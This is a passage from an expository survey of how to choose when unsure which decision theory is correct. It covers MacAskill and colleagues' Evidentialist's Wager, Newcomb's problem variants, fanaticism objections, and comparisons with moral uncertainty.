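The woman with 10% credence in EDT should therefore take one box as long as the open box holds less than $98,000. The credence in EDT she needs to justify one-boxing is higher if each extra dollar matters less to her as she gets richer. MacAskill would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 1% chance of $1 million, so for him the stakes are about 99 to 1. He calculates that a credence of 2% in EDT would be enough. The forum post *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem* calls the traditional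 ratio of 1,000 to 1 between the boxes arbitrary, since most theories that favour one-boxing do so at any ratio above 1 to 1. But the ratio can determine what someone should choose when they are unsure which theory is right.

### Three arguments for hedging

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) base an argument in *The Evidentialist's Wager* on the first and last rows of the table. In the last case, Almost Equal Amounts, both acts are worth $990,000 under EDT, but two-boxing is $980,000 better under CDT. Someone with 90% credence in EDT loses nothing by EDT's standard if she takes both boxes, and may gain a great deal by CDT's. In the first case, Empty Box, the open box contains nothing. Even if she has 90% credence in CDT, she loses nothing by CDT's standard if she takes only the closed box. It seems clear that she should two-box in Almost Equal Amounts and one-box in Empty Box. But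 EDT ranks the two acts equally in Almost Equal Amounts, and CDT ranks them equally in Empty Box, so neither theory supports both verdicts. There must be some sense of "should" in which what she should do depends on all the theories she gives some credence to.

A second argument, which MacAskill adapted from Nozick, uses two cases with very unequal stakes. In *High-Stakes Predictor I*, the closed box holds a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease if the predictor expected one-boxing, and the open box holds a stick of gum. In *High-Stakes Predictor II*, the open box holds a million doses, and the closed box holds either nothing or a million doses plus a stick of gum. EDT favours one-boxing in both cases, and CDT favours two-boxing. Yet it seems reckless to risk a million lives for a stick of gum, so MacAskill thinks a person should take one box in the first case and both in the second.

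He then has her face both cases at once, with a perfect predictor. The table shows how far each combination of choices falls short of the best one.

| First case | Second case | Shortfall under EDT | Shortfall under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | None | A million lives and a stick of gum |
| One box | Both boxes | A stick of gum | A stick of gum |
| Both boxes | One box | A million lives, less a stick of gum | A million lives |
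| Both boxes | Both boxes | A million lives | None |

The second row is the sensible choice, although neither theory ranks it best. Someone who is sure that one of the two theories, EDT or CDT, is correct would choose it knowing that the correct theory counts it as a mistake, because she also knows the mistake is tiny.

Nozick's theory also favours the second row, unless its weights are extremely lopsided, but under that theory it is simply the right choice. MacAskill objects that this misdescribes the situation, and that Nozick does not explain where the weights come from or why the two kinds of value should be added together. Treating the weights as credences explains both, since averaging by probability is the ordinary way to handle uncertainty. The two proposals would also differ in practice if someone proved that CDT was correct. A person who understood the proof would take the gum in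 the first case under meta decision theory, but would still leave it under Nozick's theory.

The high-stakes verdicts are weaker evidence for hedging than they look, because doubts about the predictor could also produce them. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, two-boxing in the second case saves about 1,010,000 lives under EDT and one-boxing about 990,000, so EDT favours two-boxing without any hedging. The theories disagree there only if the predictor is almost perfect, and it is hard to imagine being sure of that. In the first case, a causal decision theorist should take one box if she has even a slight suspicion that her choice affects what is in it.

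MacAskill replies that his judgements stay the same if he replaces the gum with the lives of ten thousand children. This helps somewhat, because a causal decision theorist would then need a suspicion of more than 1% to take one box in the first case, and an evidential decision theorist would need to think that the predictor errs at least 0.5% of the time to take both boxes in the second. But someone could still easily have such modest doubts while trying to follow the instructions.

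MacAskill and colleagues also report that, in a study they ran with other researchers, people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT than under CDT. They don't describe the study's design or the size of the effect, so this is weak evidence. A study of this kind would also need to control for participants' beliefs about the predictor. In a 1979 experiment by Kenneth MacCrimmon and a colleague, 17 of the 19 participants took one box, but they may have thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two newer studies. Most people took one box in the first, but most took both in the second, which did more to rule out backwards causation.

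In the third argument, the open box holds one dose of the cure, and the closed box holds ten doses if the predictor expected one-boxing and otherwise none. For $5, a person can read a book from the year 10,000 that conclusively explains which decision theory is correct, though she will forget its contents after she has chosen. It would be reckless not to buy it. If she is 99% confident in CDT and the predictor is right 99% of the time, she will take both boxes without the book. There is a 1% chance that the book changes her mind, and one-boxing would then save 8.8 more lives on average, so she would pay about $57 per expected life saved. But if only the correct theory matters, she shouldn't buy the book, because two-boxing without paying is better under CDT, and one-boxing without paying is better under EDT.

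MacAskill and his colleagues acknowledge that the arguments from dominance and from the book show only that her uncertainty should make some difference. Someone could follow her favourite theory and consult the others only to break ties, for example, and she would still choose well in Almost Equal Amounts and Empty Box. The claim that a large enough stake can outweigh a higher credence therefore rests mostly on cases like the two with the gum. (Philosophers who think that only the correct theory matters reject all three arguments.)

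### Smokers and psychopaths

MacAskill finds further evidence in the cases that philosophers use as counterexamples to EDT and CDT. In one, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and most people think that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke. In another, Andy Egan's *Psychopath Button* (2007), Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them and is almost certain that he isn't one, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. CDT implies that he should press it, because pressing it doesn't make him a psychopath. Most people think he shouldn't.

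MacAskill explains both of these apparently conflicting judgements by the stakes. He estimates how much is at stake under EDT relative to CDT by asking how much real risk the person would accept for the same benefit. He imagines that the smoker would accept up to about a 10% chance that smoking moved her into a group with a high risk of cancer, which makes the ratio about 10 to 1. He imagines that Paul would refuse even a 1% risk of causing his own death, which makes the ratio more than 99 to 1. For a person whose credence in EDT is between 1% and about 9%, meta decision theory therefore favours both smoking and leaving the button alone.

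If this is right, changing the stakes should change the verdicts. MacAskill supposes that the lesion causes people both to smoke before their 35th birthday and to burst into flames on that day. Susan turns 35 tomorrow and has only a passing wish for a cigarette. He thinks she clearly shouldn't smoke. In his version of the button case, it is 1890, and one of the world's two psychopaths is the infant Hitler. The other may be Paul, who has a few hours to live and only slightly prefers living them to Hitler's dying. MacAskill thinks Paul should press the button.

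MacAskill also tried a version of Newcomb's problem with evenly balanced stakes, in which the open box holds $10 and the closed box $20 or nothing. Though he used to consider himself a committed one-boxer, he felt almost no inclination to one-box until the closed box might hold twenty times as much as the open one. With a perfect predictor, the stakes are then 19 to 1 in favour of one-boxing, so he was hedging like someone with a credence of about 5% in evidential decision theory (EDT). He concludes that the appeal of one-boxing in the usual version is good evidence only that EDT deserves a small credence.

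The explanation is simple and fits all these judgements, although most of the judgements and all of the estimated ratios are MacAskill's own. One rival comes from James Joyce, who defends CDT by noting that Paul learns something about himself as he leans towards pressing the button. He becomes more confident that he is a psychopath, so he leans away from it, becomes less confident, and leans back, until pressing and not pressing look equally good. MacAskill's best reply is that Joyce is trying to explain the judgement that pressing the button would be a mistake, but his account implies that it doesn't matter what Paul does.

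### One scale for both theories

All these calculations assume that we can compare what is at stake under EDT with what is at stake under CDT. Such comparisons are a serious problem for people who are unsure about morality. Suppose someone can save five people by killing one, and divides her credence between a theory that requires the killing and a theory that forbids it. Neither theory gives a way to tell whether refusing to kill is a greater wrong under the first than killing is under the second.

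MacAskill and colleagues argue that EDT and CDT are much easier to compare. Both calculate an expected value, and they differ only in which probabilities they use. The person choosing, or the moral view she accepts, determines what the outcomes are worth. She should therefore use the same values in both calculations, which puts the results on one scale.

Some decision theorists construct a person's values from her preferences instead of taking them as given. The proposal then needs more support, because someone who satisfies EDT's conditions on preference won't satisfy CDT's. Joyce proved a theorem that covers both theories. It concerns preferences under a supposition, such as preferring a walk if it is sunny to reading indoors if it rains. A person's preferences under one supposition are enough to determine how much she values each outcome, so MacAskill and his colleagues choose a supposition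 she is already certain of, such as that it will either rain or not. Supposing this changes nothing, so it doesn't matter whether she supposes it causally or evidentially, and both theories yield the same values.

Even though EDT and CDT assign the same values to outcomes, an expected life saved won't necessarily count equally in favor of an act under both theories. But they assign every act the same value when the act is evidence only of its own effects. If a person can pull a child out of a pond and nobody has predicted what she will do, it would be odd to think she has a stronger reason to save the child if CDT is correct than if EDT is.

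Critics may still suspect that this scale favours EDT from the start. A similar objection arises in the dispute between total utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarians, who want to maximise the average. If we suppose that the two theories have equal stakes in a world with one person, giving an extra unit of welfare to each of *n* people is *n* times as important under the total theory. Someone unsure which theory is right would then nearly always follow the total theory, and some philosophers think this is a good reason to reject that scale.

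MacAskill and his colleagues answer with a case in which the common scale favours CDT. A woman can take a closed box alone or take it along with $10,000, and all the money she gets will go to an effective charity. The box holds $20,000 if a 99% reliable predictor expected her to take it alone. Her evil twin faces the same choice with half the amounts, will choose as she does, and gives his money to a cause that exactly undoes the charity's work. Without the twin, one-boxing would be $9,600 better under EDT. With the twin, it is only $4,800 better, because her one-boxing is evidence that he one-boxes too and so probably gives more to his cause. The stake under CDT is $10,000 either way. Which theory has more at stake therefore depends on who else is making similar choices, not on the scale alone.

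### The wager

Many other people may be making similar choices. Suppose an altruistic woman faces the boxes with the cure, the predictor is perfect, and *n* people, including her, face separate copies of the problem and will all choose alike. Under EDT, taking one box is evidence that everyone saves ten lives instead of one, so 9*n* lives are at stake. Under CDT, her choice doesn't affect theirs, and only the single dose in her own open box is at stake.

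If her credence in EDT is 1%, one-boxing has the higher meta expected value when

0.01 × 9*n* > 0.99 × 1

which is true once *n* is greater than 11. With twelve deciders, she should take one box although she is 99% confident that CDT is correct. MacAskill and his colleagues call this argument the *Evidentialist's Wager*. They think it works equally well for functional decision theory (FDT), under which a person also takes other deciders' choices into account without affecting them causally. It doesn't work for someone who cares only about her own prize, because it makes no difference to her what the others get.

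Their own, less idealised calculation assumes a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Under EDT, 8.8 lives are then at stake for each decider, and other people's choices have to multiply this by 11.25 to outweigh a 99% credence in CDT. Those choices don't have to match hers exactly. If her one-boxing makes each of the others 1% more likely to one-box, 1,025 of them are enough.

Nobody knows how many such people there are, but the future population could be very large. The paper cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that the Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ more human lives. If one in a billion of them faced a similar problem and had this 1% correlation with her, about 880,000 lives would be at stake under EDT, and a credence in EDT of little more than one in a million would be enough to favour one-boxing. MacAskill and his colleagues conclude that altruists should generally act as EDT recommends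 even if they have much more credence in CDT. They admit that people can reasonably disagree about the numbers, but anyone who rejects the wager for that reason still accepts that distant strangers are relevant to whether to take one box or two.

### Opposite deciders and evil twins

Other deciders don't always raise the stakes, because some might tend to two-box when she one-boxes. If she expects as many of these *anti-correlated* deciders as correlated ones, including herself, her choice is no evidence about how many lives will be saved overall, and CDT determines what she should do. If she expects more anti-correlated deciders, she should two-box even if she is certain of EDT, because two-boxing is then evidence that more lives will be saved. MacAskill and his colleagues think she should expect more correlated ones unless she has some reason to consider herself unusual, because generalising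 from one's own case is ordinary inductive reasoning. They add that an exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence.

They say much the same about evil twins, who choose as she does but want the opposite. One evil twin can lower the stakes under EDT, but among a vast number of deciders, it would be a coincidence if the good and evil twins cancelled out.

The appeal to coincidence is not enough in either case. EDT evaluates her choice by what it is evidence of, given her beliefs, not by the actual totals. Suppose she is sure that one kind of twin outnumbers the other by a million, but thinks good and evil twins are equally likely to be the majority. This imbalance doesn't raise the stakes under EDT, because one-boxing is as likely to be very bad news about the others as very good news.

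To restore the wager, she needs a reason, even a slight one, to think one imbalance more likely than the other. If she gives a surplus of good twins a probability of 51%, the expected surplus is 20,000. She has some reason to lean that way, because she knows of one person who both reasons as she does and wants what she wants, namely herself. People who reason alike may also be more likely to want similar things. Both considerations favour the wager, which the huge population figures alone don't support.

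### Infinite worlds

According to several leading theories in cosmology, the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many exact copies of every person. This should make the wager overwhelming, but it also makes the wager hard to state. The agent's copies would save infinitely many lives whether they all one-box or all two-box. In standard arithmetic the two infinities are equal, so EDT would rank the two choices equally.

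MacAskill and colleagues therefore borrow a principle from Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, in a version that Frank Arntzenius adapted to acts. The principle applies to a series of ever larger regions of space and time, centred on the person choosing. One act is better than another if its expected value is higher in every region beyond some size. A region with a thousand copies of her contains 10,000 saved lives if they one-box and 1,000 if they two-box, and this gap grows with the region. The stake under CDT stays at one life. So for any credence in EDT above zero, one-boxing has the higher expected value in every region beyond some size. This remains true even if a life counts a million times as much under CDT, because the gap under EDT eventually outgrows any fixed multiple.

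The principle conflicts with another very plausible one, *Pareto*. Under Pareto, if two worlds contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both, neither world is better. But suppose we rearrange the people in each outcome, without changing how well off any of them is, so that those whom anti-correlated deciders save are always closer to her than those whom correlated deciders save. Two-boxing now comes out ahead when we compare outcomes over growing regions. It is hard to see why an altruist should care where people are.

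Giving up the principle also has a drawback. Amanda Askell has shown that if we accept Pareto and some other plausible assumptions, many pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable, meaning that neither world is better and they are not equally good. MacAskill and his colleagues therefore restrict their conclusion to people who want to avoid such incomparability. Someone who accepts Askell's result may be unable to compare the options under EDT, and so have no basis for a wager.

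### Small credences and large stakes

An argument that works for any credence above zero may also support conclusions we should reject. Baker (2024) makes this objection to averaging across moral theories in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*. Suppose that one act scores 10 and another 5 on a moderate theory, while on an extreme theory they score 5 and 1,000,000. For someone with a credence of 0.99999 in the moderate theory, the acts average about 10 and 15. If she goes by the averages, she should choose the second act, even though she is almost certain that the theory favoring it is false. Baker calls this *fanaticism*. The wager has the same structure once the number of correlated deciders is large enough.

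One remedy is to convert the scores into a utility that levels off towards a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, the averages in Baker's example become 9.97 and 5, and the moderate theory wins. But the ceiling hides differences that should matter. Suppose 100,000 is at stake on a theory with a credence of 49%, and 10,000 on a rival with a credence of 51%. Both stakes are practically at the ceiling, so the rival wins, although only a tenth as much is at stake on it. An uncertain person should also have some doubt about whether to use a ceiling at all. If she hedges against that doubt, far more will be at stake on the method without a ceiling, and Baker points out that reasoning like the wager's would then favour that method.

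Weighting for risk doesn't help much either. If she squares her credences, 1% counts as 0.01%, but a larger number of deciders will make up for it. She might instead ignore theories she knows are false. Baker replies that we don't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false, and given how many philosophers take one box, hardly anyone can claim to know that EDT is false.

Some decision theories are more extreme than EDT. *Maximax*, for example, ranks acts by their best possible outcome. Suppose someone can either save one life for certain or take a gamble with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives. The gamble is worth a ten-thousandth of a life in expectation, but 10¹⁶ lives under maximax. If we put maximax on the common scale, a credence in it of 1 in 10¹⁵ adds about ten lives to the gamble's average value across theories, so she should take the gamble and let the one person die.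 Almost nobody accepts maximax, but a credence of exactly zero is hard to justify. The method that makes EDT and CDT easy to compare also gives foolish theories a lot of influence.

This is a strong objection to using the wager on someone who is all but certain of CDT. It is a much weaker objection to using it on a woman who has a 10% credence in EDT and expects there to be a few hundred similar deciders. She isn't relying on a tiny probability, and hedging is no stranger for her than insuring a house. MacAskill and his colleagues say hedging is appropriate when the credences "aren't very different", but meta decision theory contains no such limit, and any cut-off would need its own defence.

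### Other ways to scale the theories

One way to prevent domination is to stretch or shrink each theory's values in every choice until the gap between the best and worst acts is the same under all of them. With only two acts and two theories, the theory with the higher credence then always wins, however many correlated deciders there are. But it also wins in the case of the million doses and the stick of gum, so someone who is 51% confident in CDT should take the gum. Baker similarly complains that statistical methods of putting moral theories on a common scale avoid fanaticism only by making a person insensitive to how much is at stake.

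Another possibility is a fixed exchange rate, so that a life counts *k* times as much under CDT as under EDT. In the simplest version of the wager, one-boxing then wins only if there are more than 11*k* deciders. The choice still depends somewhat on the stakes, but no rate seems better supported than any other, except the rate of one that the common scale is based on. With a rate of a million, pulling a child out of a pond would matter a million times as much if CDT were correct as if EDT were, although the two theories agree completely about the pond.

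## Why is uncertainty about decision theory harder to handle than moral uncertainty?

Meta decision theory averages an act's value across decision theories, and many philosophers treat moral uncertainty the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenist theologians in the seventeenth century held that a person unsure about morality should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Their Jesuit opponents allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. Under both rules, it makes no difference how badly wrong the act might be.

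It does make a difference under the usual modern treatment, which is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*. An act's choiceworthiness under a moral theory is a number for how strongly the theory favours it. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average of these numbers, each weighted by the person's credence in the theory:

EC(A) = C(T₁) · CW₁(A) + C(T₂) · CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) · CWₙ(A)

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to order fish or lentils. She would enjoy the fish a little more, but she isn't sure whether the suffering of fish matters morally.

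| | Only people matter (70%) | Fish matter too (30%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | −20 | −4.6 |
| Lentils | 1 | 1 | 1 |

She should order the lentils, even though the fish is probably harmless and she would enjoy it more.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend this method under certain conditions. Each theory has to determine which act is better and by how much, these differences have to be comparable across theories, and the person needs well-defined credences in the theories.

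The formula for handling moral uncertainty is the one for expected utility, with moral theories in place of states. A person who is unsure about morality can therefore use decision theory to handle her doubts, but someone who is unsure about decision theory has to rely on the same field she is unsure about.

### Averaging is itself in dispute

Suppose a woman has 85% credence in expected utility theory and 15% in maximin, and that utility equals money. She can take $40 or toss a fair coin that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss is worth $50 under expected utility theory and nothing under maximin. To compare it with the $40, she has to combine those two values into one, and each theory of risk suggests a way to do it.

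| Way of combining the theories | Toss | $40 for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.85 × 50 = 42.5 | 40 |
| Risk-weighted, squaring her credences | 0.85² × 50 = 36.1 | 40 |
| Maximin | 0 | 40 |

Only averaging favours the toss. She isn't sure that averaging is the right way to deal with the coin, so it is hard to see why she should be sure that it is the right way to deal with the theories. If she averages because she finds expected utility theory most likely, her doubts about it don't affect how she combines the two theories.

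Van Capelleveen (2022), in *Effective Altruism and Decision-Making for the Clueless*, makes this objection for people with imprecise credences. They can't maximise expected value, because their credences don't determine one, and philosophers disagree about what they should do instead. Van Capelleveen constructs several rules for people who are unsure which of the proposed answers is right, and finds that each rule is a variation on one of those answers. Anyone who adopts one of these rules must therefore take her doubts about a principle seriously when it applies to acts, but ignore them when almost the same principle applies to theories. He concludes that people should leave this kind of uncertainty out of their decisions.

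Someone unsure which decision theory is right could avoid combining the theories by following whichever one she has the most credence in, but the result then depends on how she counts theories. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended this rule for moral uncertainty, count two views as one theory only if they can never disagree about what to do. By that count, each attitude to risk that Buchak's approach allows is a separate theory. Suppose she is 95% confident in the approach but spreads that credence evenly over a hundred possible attitudes. Each gets less than 1%, so she would follow expected utility theory even with only 3% credence in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gustafsson later gave up the rule because it can recommend a sequence of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative on every theory the person gives credence to.

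The best reply is that she has to handle her uncertainty somehow, and no method is neutral. Ignoring the less likely theories is a disputed method too. She can rely on averaging for now and examine it later, as Neurath's sailors rely on one beam while replacing another. She can also check how much her choice depends on averaging. If the certain amount were $30, squaring her credences would favour the toss too, and only maximin would still favour the certain money.

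This seems enough to justify averaging provisionally. But when the methods disagree, as they do about the $40, she can't settle the disagreement by asking which works best, because expected utility theory and maximin each meet their own standard.

### Two ways to average

Now suppose the woman is sure she should average and is unsure only whether causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT) is correct. She still has to decide whether to weight the theories by her overall credences in them or by her credences given each act. MacAskill calls these options meta causal and meta evidential decision theory.

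The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes causal from probabilistic independence. Two claims are causally independent if the truth of one has no causal influence on the truth of the other. They are probabilistically independent if learning one wouldn't change a person's credence in the other. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box can't make EDT correct, so an agent's act and the correct theory are causally independent. But if she considers herself a fairly good judge of arguments, one-boxing would be some evidence that the case for EDT is better than she thought.

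Suppose she is almost certain of CDT. Her credence in EDT is 0.08% overall, 1% given that she takes one box, and 0.05% given that she takes both. These figures imply that she thinks there is about a 3% chance that she will take one box. The boxes hold the usual amounts and the predictor is right 99% of the time, so her credence that the million is in the box is about 4.1%.

| | Value under CDT | Value under EDT | Average with overall credences | Average with credences given the act |
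|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $41,000 | $990,000 | $41,759 | $50,490 |
| Two-boxing | $42,000 | $11,000 | $41,975 | $41,984 |

If she uses her overall credences, the average for one-boxing is 0.9992 × $41,000 + 0.0008 × $990,000, and she should take both boxes. If she uses her credences given the act, the average for one-boxing is 0.99 × $41,000 + 0.01 × $990,000, and she should take one box.

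This is the dispute between CDT and EDT again, with the correct theory in place of the contents of the closed box. She two-boxes if she treats the theories as a causal decision theorist treats those contents, and one-boxes if she treats them as an evidential decision theorist does. She wanted the average to be fair to both theories, but she can't calculate it without siding with one of them.

The two averages can also disagree when she takes both theories seriously. Suppose the open box holds $490,000, which makes the stakes equal under CDT and EDT. She gives herself a 20% chance of one-boxing. Her credence in EDT is 80% given one-boxing and 35% given two-boxing, so it is 44% overall. Averaging with her overall credences makes two-boxing $58,800 better, while averaging with her credences given each act makes one-boxing $205,800 better.

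An evidential decision theorist can give much the same reply as in the case of the smoker's craving. By the time the woman chooses, she has already read the arguments and noticed which ones convince her, so her act gives her no further evidence about which theory is correct. Her credences given each act therefore equal her overall credences, and the two averages are the same. Most people are probably in her position most of the time, so the problem should be rare. It could still arise for someone who doesn't know which arguments will convince her until she reaches for the boxes.

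Moral uncertainty has this problem too. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Jennifer Rose Carr (2021) uses a formula for expected choiceworthiness that includes a person's credence in each moral theory on the supposition that she performs the act. Carr leaves open whether the supposition is causal or evidential. Suppose the woman in the restaurant thinks she is a decent person who would hardly ever order fish if fish mattered. Her credence that fish matter is still 30% overall, but only 2% given that she orders the fish. Using the 2% credence, the fish gets 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × (−20) = 1.56, and the lentils still get 1. She should then order the fish because ordering it would be good evidence that fish don't matter.

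That seems a terrible reason to order fish, and it may make the causal average look like the obvious one to use in ethics. The diner can accept this and use that average, but the woman with the boxes can't do so as easily, because two-boxers think one-boxers have a bad reason of much the same form.

### Theories that evaluate different things

CDT and EDT assign a value to each act now available. Updateless theories assign values to policies, and functional decision theory (FDT) assigns them to outputs of a decision procedure. To average across all these theories, we have to convert the values of policies and outputs into values of acts.

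The obvious conversion is to give each act the value of the policy or output that leads to it. This works well in the usual version of Newcomb's problem. But suppose both boxes are transparent and a woman sees $1 million in the large one. The predictor filled it if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 on seeing the large box full. Under CDT and EDT, taking both boxes is now $1,000 better. The updateless theory uses the values the policies had before she looked, when taking only the large box was worth $979,000 more than taking both. If these amounts count equally, any credence in the updateless theory above 1 in 980 favours leaving the $1,000.

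Now suppose that only one person in a thousand ever faces the boxes. If we assess the policies before anyone is selected, taking only the large box is worth just $979 more, and a person needs a credence in the updateless theory of more than 50.5% to justify leaving the $1,000. The updateless theory ranks the policies the same way before and after selection, so someone certain of it would take only the large box on either assessment. The theory therefore gives an uncertain person no reason to use the larger figure, calculated after selection, rather than the $979.

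She might argue for the larger figure on the grounds that she knows she was selected. But she also knows that the large box is full, and if she takes that into account, the advantage of leaving the $1,000 disappears. She would need a reason to use one of these facts and not the other.

A further problem with FDT is that it may not supply a definite number. Suppose the predictor relied on a rough psychological profile instead of modelling her procedure step by step. Under FDT, one-boxing is $979,000 better if the profile is similar enough to count as running her procedure, and two-boxing is $1,000 better if it isn't. FDT has no precise standard of similarity, so there may be no fact about which of these figures, or which figure in between, is right.

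Moral theories can also lack definite numbers. Carr discusses *merely ordinal* theories, which rank acts but don't determine how much better one is than another. Averaging a ranking with a number makes no sense in either ethics or decision theory, and Carr calls this the hard problem of intertheoretic comparisons. Maximin arguably raises it too. The calculation with the coin gave the toss a value of 0 and the certain money a value of 40 under maximin, but values of 0 and 4,000 would give the same ranking, and the average would then favour the certain money by a wide margin.

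One response is to let each theory vote on the acts, with votes weighted by credence. Carr objects that this treats every theory as if it only ranked the acts, and so discards information that matters according to some theories. Another response is to invent numbers for a theory that only ranks acts, for instance by giving the worst act 1, the next worst 2, and so on, but the gaps between those numbers aren't part of the theory.

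Carr proposes representing such theories with *imprecise choiceworthiness*, a range of values instead of a single number. Chile's latitude is likewise a range, 17 to 56 degrees south, and more information would not narrow it to a point. Under one common rule, an act is permissible if it has the highest average value on at least one way of making the values precise. Suppose a woman has 10% credence in FDT and 90% in CDT, and faces a predictor that used the psychological profile. One-boxing could be as much as $97,000 better on average or as much as $1,000 worse, so the rule permits either choice. If she had only 0.05% credence in FDT, two-boxing would be better on average throughout the range.

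A range can therefore replace a missing number and still rule out some options, although a wider range rules out fewer. A merely ordinal theory only ranks options, so the differences between them could be any size, and Carr accepts that the usual rules then forbid hardly anything. A 1% credence in such a theory is enough to permit whatever it ranks highest. Carr thinks few credible theories are merely ordinal. Such a theory could rank donating $5,000 to a malaria charity above donating $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it couldn't count the bombing as *much* worse than the smaller donation.

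Imprecise values raise a separate puzzle. In Carr's example, a person divides her credence equally between two moral theories, each of which can be made precise in two ways, x and y. The table shows the averages for two acts, A and B.

| First theory | Second theory | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | 4.5 | 1 |
| y | y | 0 | 2 |
| x | y | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| y | x | 2 | 1.5 |

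If we pair x with x and y with y, B is permissible because it is better in the second row. If we pair x with y, B is never better and so isn't permissible. Nothing in either theory determines which values to pair, even if we have a common scale. Counting all four combinations avoids an arbitrary choice but can hide facts about how two theories compare. If the theories are alike except that one also values happiness, that theory should assign a happy outcome a higher value than the other does, however we make the two precise. Some of the mixed combinations would reverse this order.

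Carr had earlier proposed doing without theories altogether, in "Normative Uncertainty without Theories" (2020). A person can have credences directly about how choiceworthy an act is, whatever makes it so, and average over those:

E(A) = C(A has value v₁) · v₁ + C(A has value v₂) · v₂ + …

The values can already include uncertainty about the facts, and Carr notes that the method then also covers uncertainty about decision theory. For example, someone might be 5% confident that one-boxing is better by $979,000 and 95% confident that two-boxing is better by $1,000. Weighted by her confidence, one-boxing is better by $48,000, and she doesn't have to assign a credence to EDT or FDT by name.

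Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, objects that the need to justify comparisons isn't specific to theories, so removing theories doesn't remove it. Aboodi also argues that people can still apply Carr's method. The objection seems right, because in the transparent-boxes case, a woman who uses Carr's method still has to decide whether to put her credence on a difference of $979,000 or of $979.

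### What a credence in a decision theory means

All these calculations take for granted that a person has credences in decision theories. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's confidence by how she would act on it, and Savage's axioms let us derive credences from preferences between acts. If credences are defined by choices in this way, saying that someone has "30% credence in CDT" may already assume a decision theory.

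Suppose a woman values money linearly and will pay at most $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if CDT is correct. If she maximises expected utility, her credence in CDT is 30%. If she instead squares each probability before weighting payoffs by it, her credence is about 55%. An observer therefore has to know how she makes decisions to infer her credence from the price. She may not know this herself if her uncertainty extends to attitudes to risk.

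A better method, closer to Savage's, is to ask which of two bets she prefers. She could be offered a choice between the ticket on CDT and a ticket that pays $100 if someone draws a red ball from an urn of 100. If she is indifferent when 30 of the balls are red, her credence in CDT is 30% whether she averages or squares, since both rules rank a prize higher when it is more likely. But the method fails for someone who chooses by maximin. Both tickets might pay nothing, so she is indifferent between them as long as at least one ball isn't red, and her choices don't show any particular credence in CDT.

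Denying that choices define credences is more promising. Van Capelleveen describes a credence as an attitude to a claim, like belief but with degrees. On this view, the woman's confidence in CDT helps to explain what she will pay for the ticket, but she would have that confidence even if nobody offered her a ticket. A formal representation of confidence doesn't have to start from choices alone either. The theorem by James Joyce that MacAskill and colleagues use to put CDT and EDT on one scale starts from judgements of likelihood as well as preferences. An example of such a judgement is that rain, supposing it is cloudy, is more likely than a breeze, supposing it is sunny.

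If this is right, a person can have a credence in a decision theory before she has a theory of how to act on that credence. It is still hard to say why her credence should be 30% rather than 20%, but the same is true of moral theories. *Moral Uncertainty* points out that fundamental moral truths are necessary truths, so we can't directly check people's confidence in them against how often they turn out to be correct. Claims about which decision theory is correct are presumably similar.

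### Where moral uncertainty is worse

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty don't agree on a method. Some favour averaging across theories, others follow the most probable theory, and others choose the act that is most likely to be permissible. Those who average disagree about how to put the theories on one scale. A person who is unsure about these questions faces a regress of theories about theories, just as someone unsure about decision theory does.

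Moral uncertainty can even include the dispute about averaging. MacAskill and colleagues point out that we can regard risk-neutral and risk-averse utilitarianism as two moral theories. Suppose a doctor can either save one person for certain or take an even chance of saving three. The risk-neutral theory favours the gamble, and a sufficiently risk-averse one favours saving the one. If the doctor isn't sure how much risk she may morally take with people's lives, she has no more reason than the woman with the coin to treat averaging as neutral.

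Comparing how much is at stake is also often harder in ethics. Carr imagines one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only virtue does. Neither theory contains an exchange rate between happiness and virtue, so averaging their values is like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. Kantian ethics distinguishes acts that satisfy the categorical imperative from acts that violate it, but it doesn't determine how many lies are as wrong as a murder.

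Moral philosophers have several proposals for comparing such theories, all of them disputed. One is to use what the theories have in common. If two theories both assign value to welfare and differ only about beauty, a unit of welfare can count equally under both, but this doesn't help with utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. MacAskill suggests that choiceworthiness is an objective quantity, like electric charge, which different theories assign differently. Critics reply that a theory's numbers may be only a convenient way to represent its ranking. A third proposal is to scale the theories so that their values have the same variance across all possible acts. But there are infinitely many possible acts, and the variance depends on how much weight each one gets.

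CDT and EDT are much easier to compare, because the person choosing can use the same utilities for both. This also makes Carr's puzzle about pairing less troublesome. Suppose a person has no precise rate at which she would trade money for lives. The rate comes from her and not from either theory, so any precise rate we try under CDT must be paired with the same rate under EDT. This doesn't help when the imprecision comes from the theory itself, as with FDT's lack of a standard for similarity.

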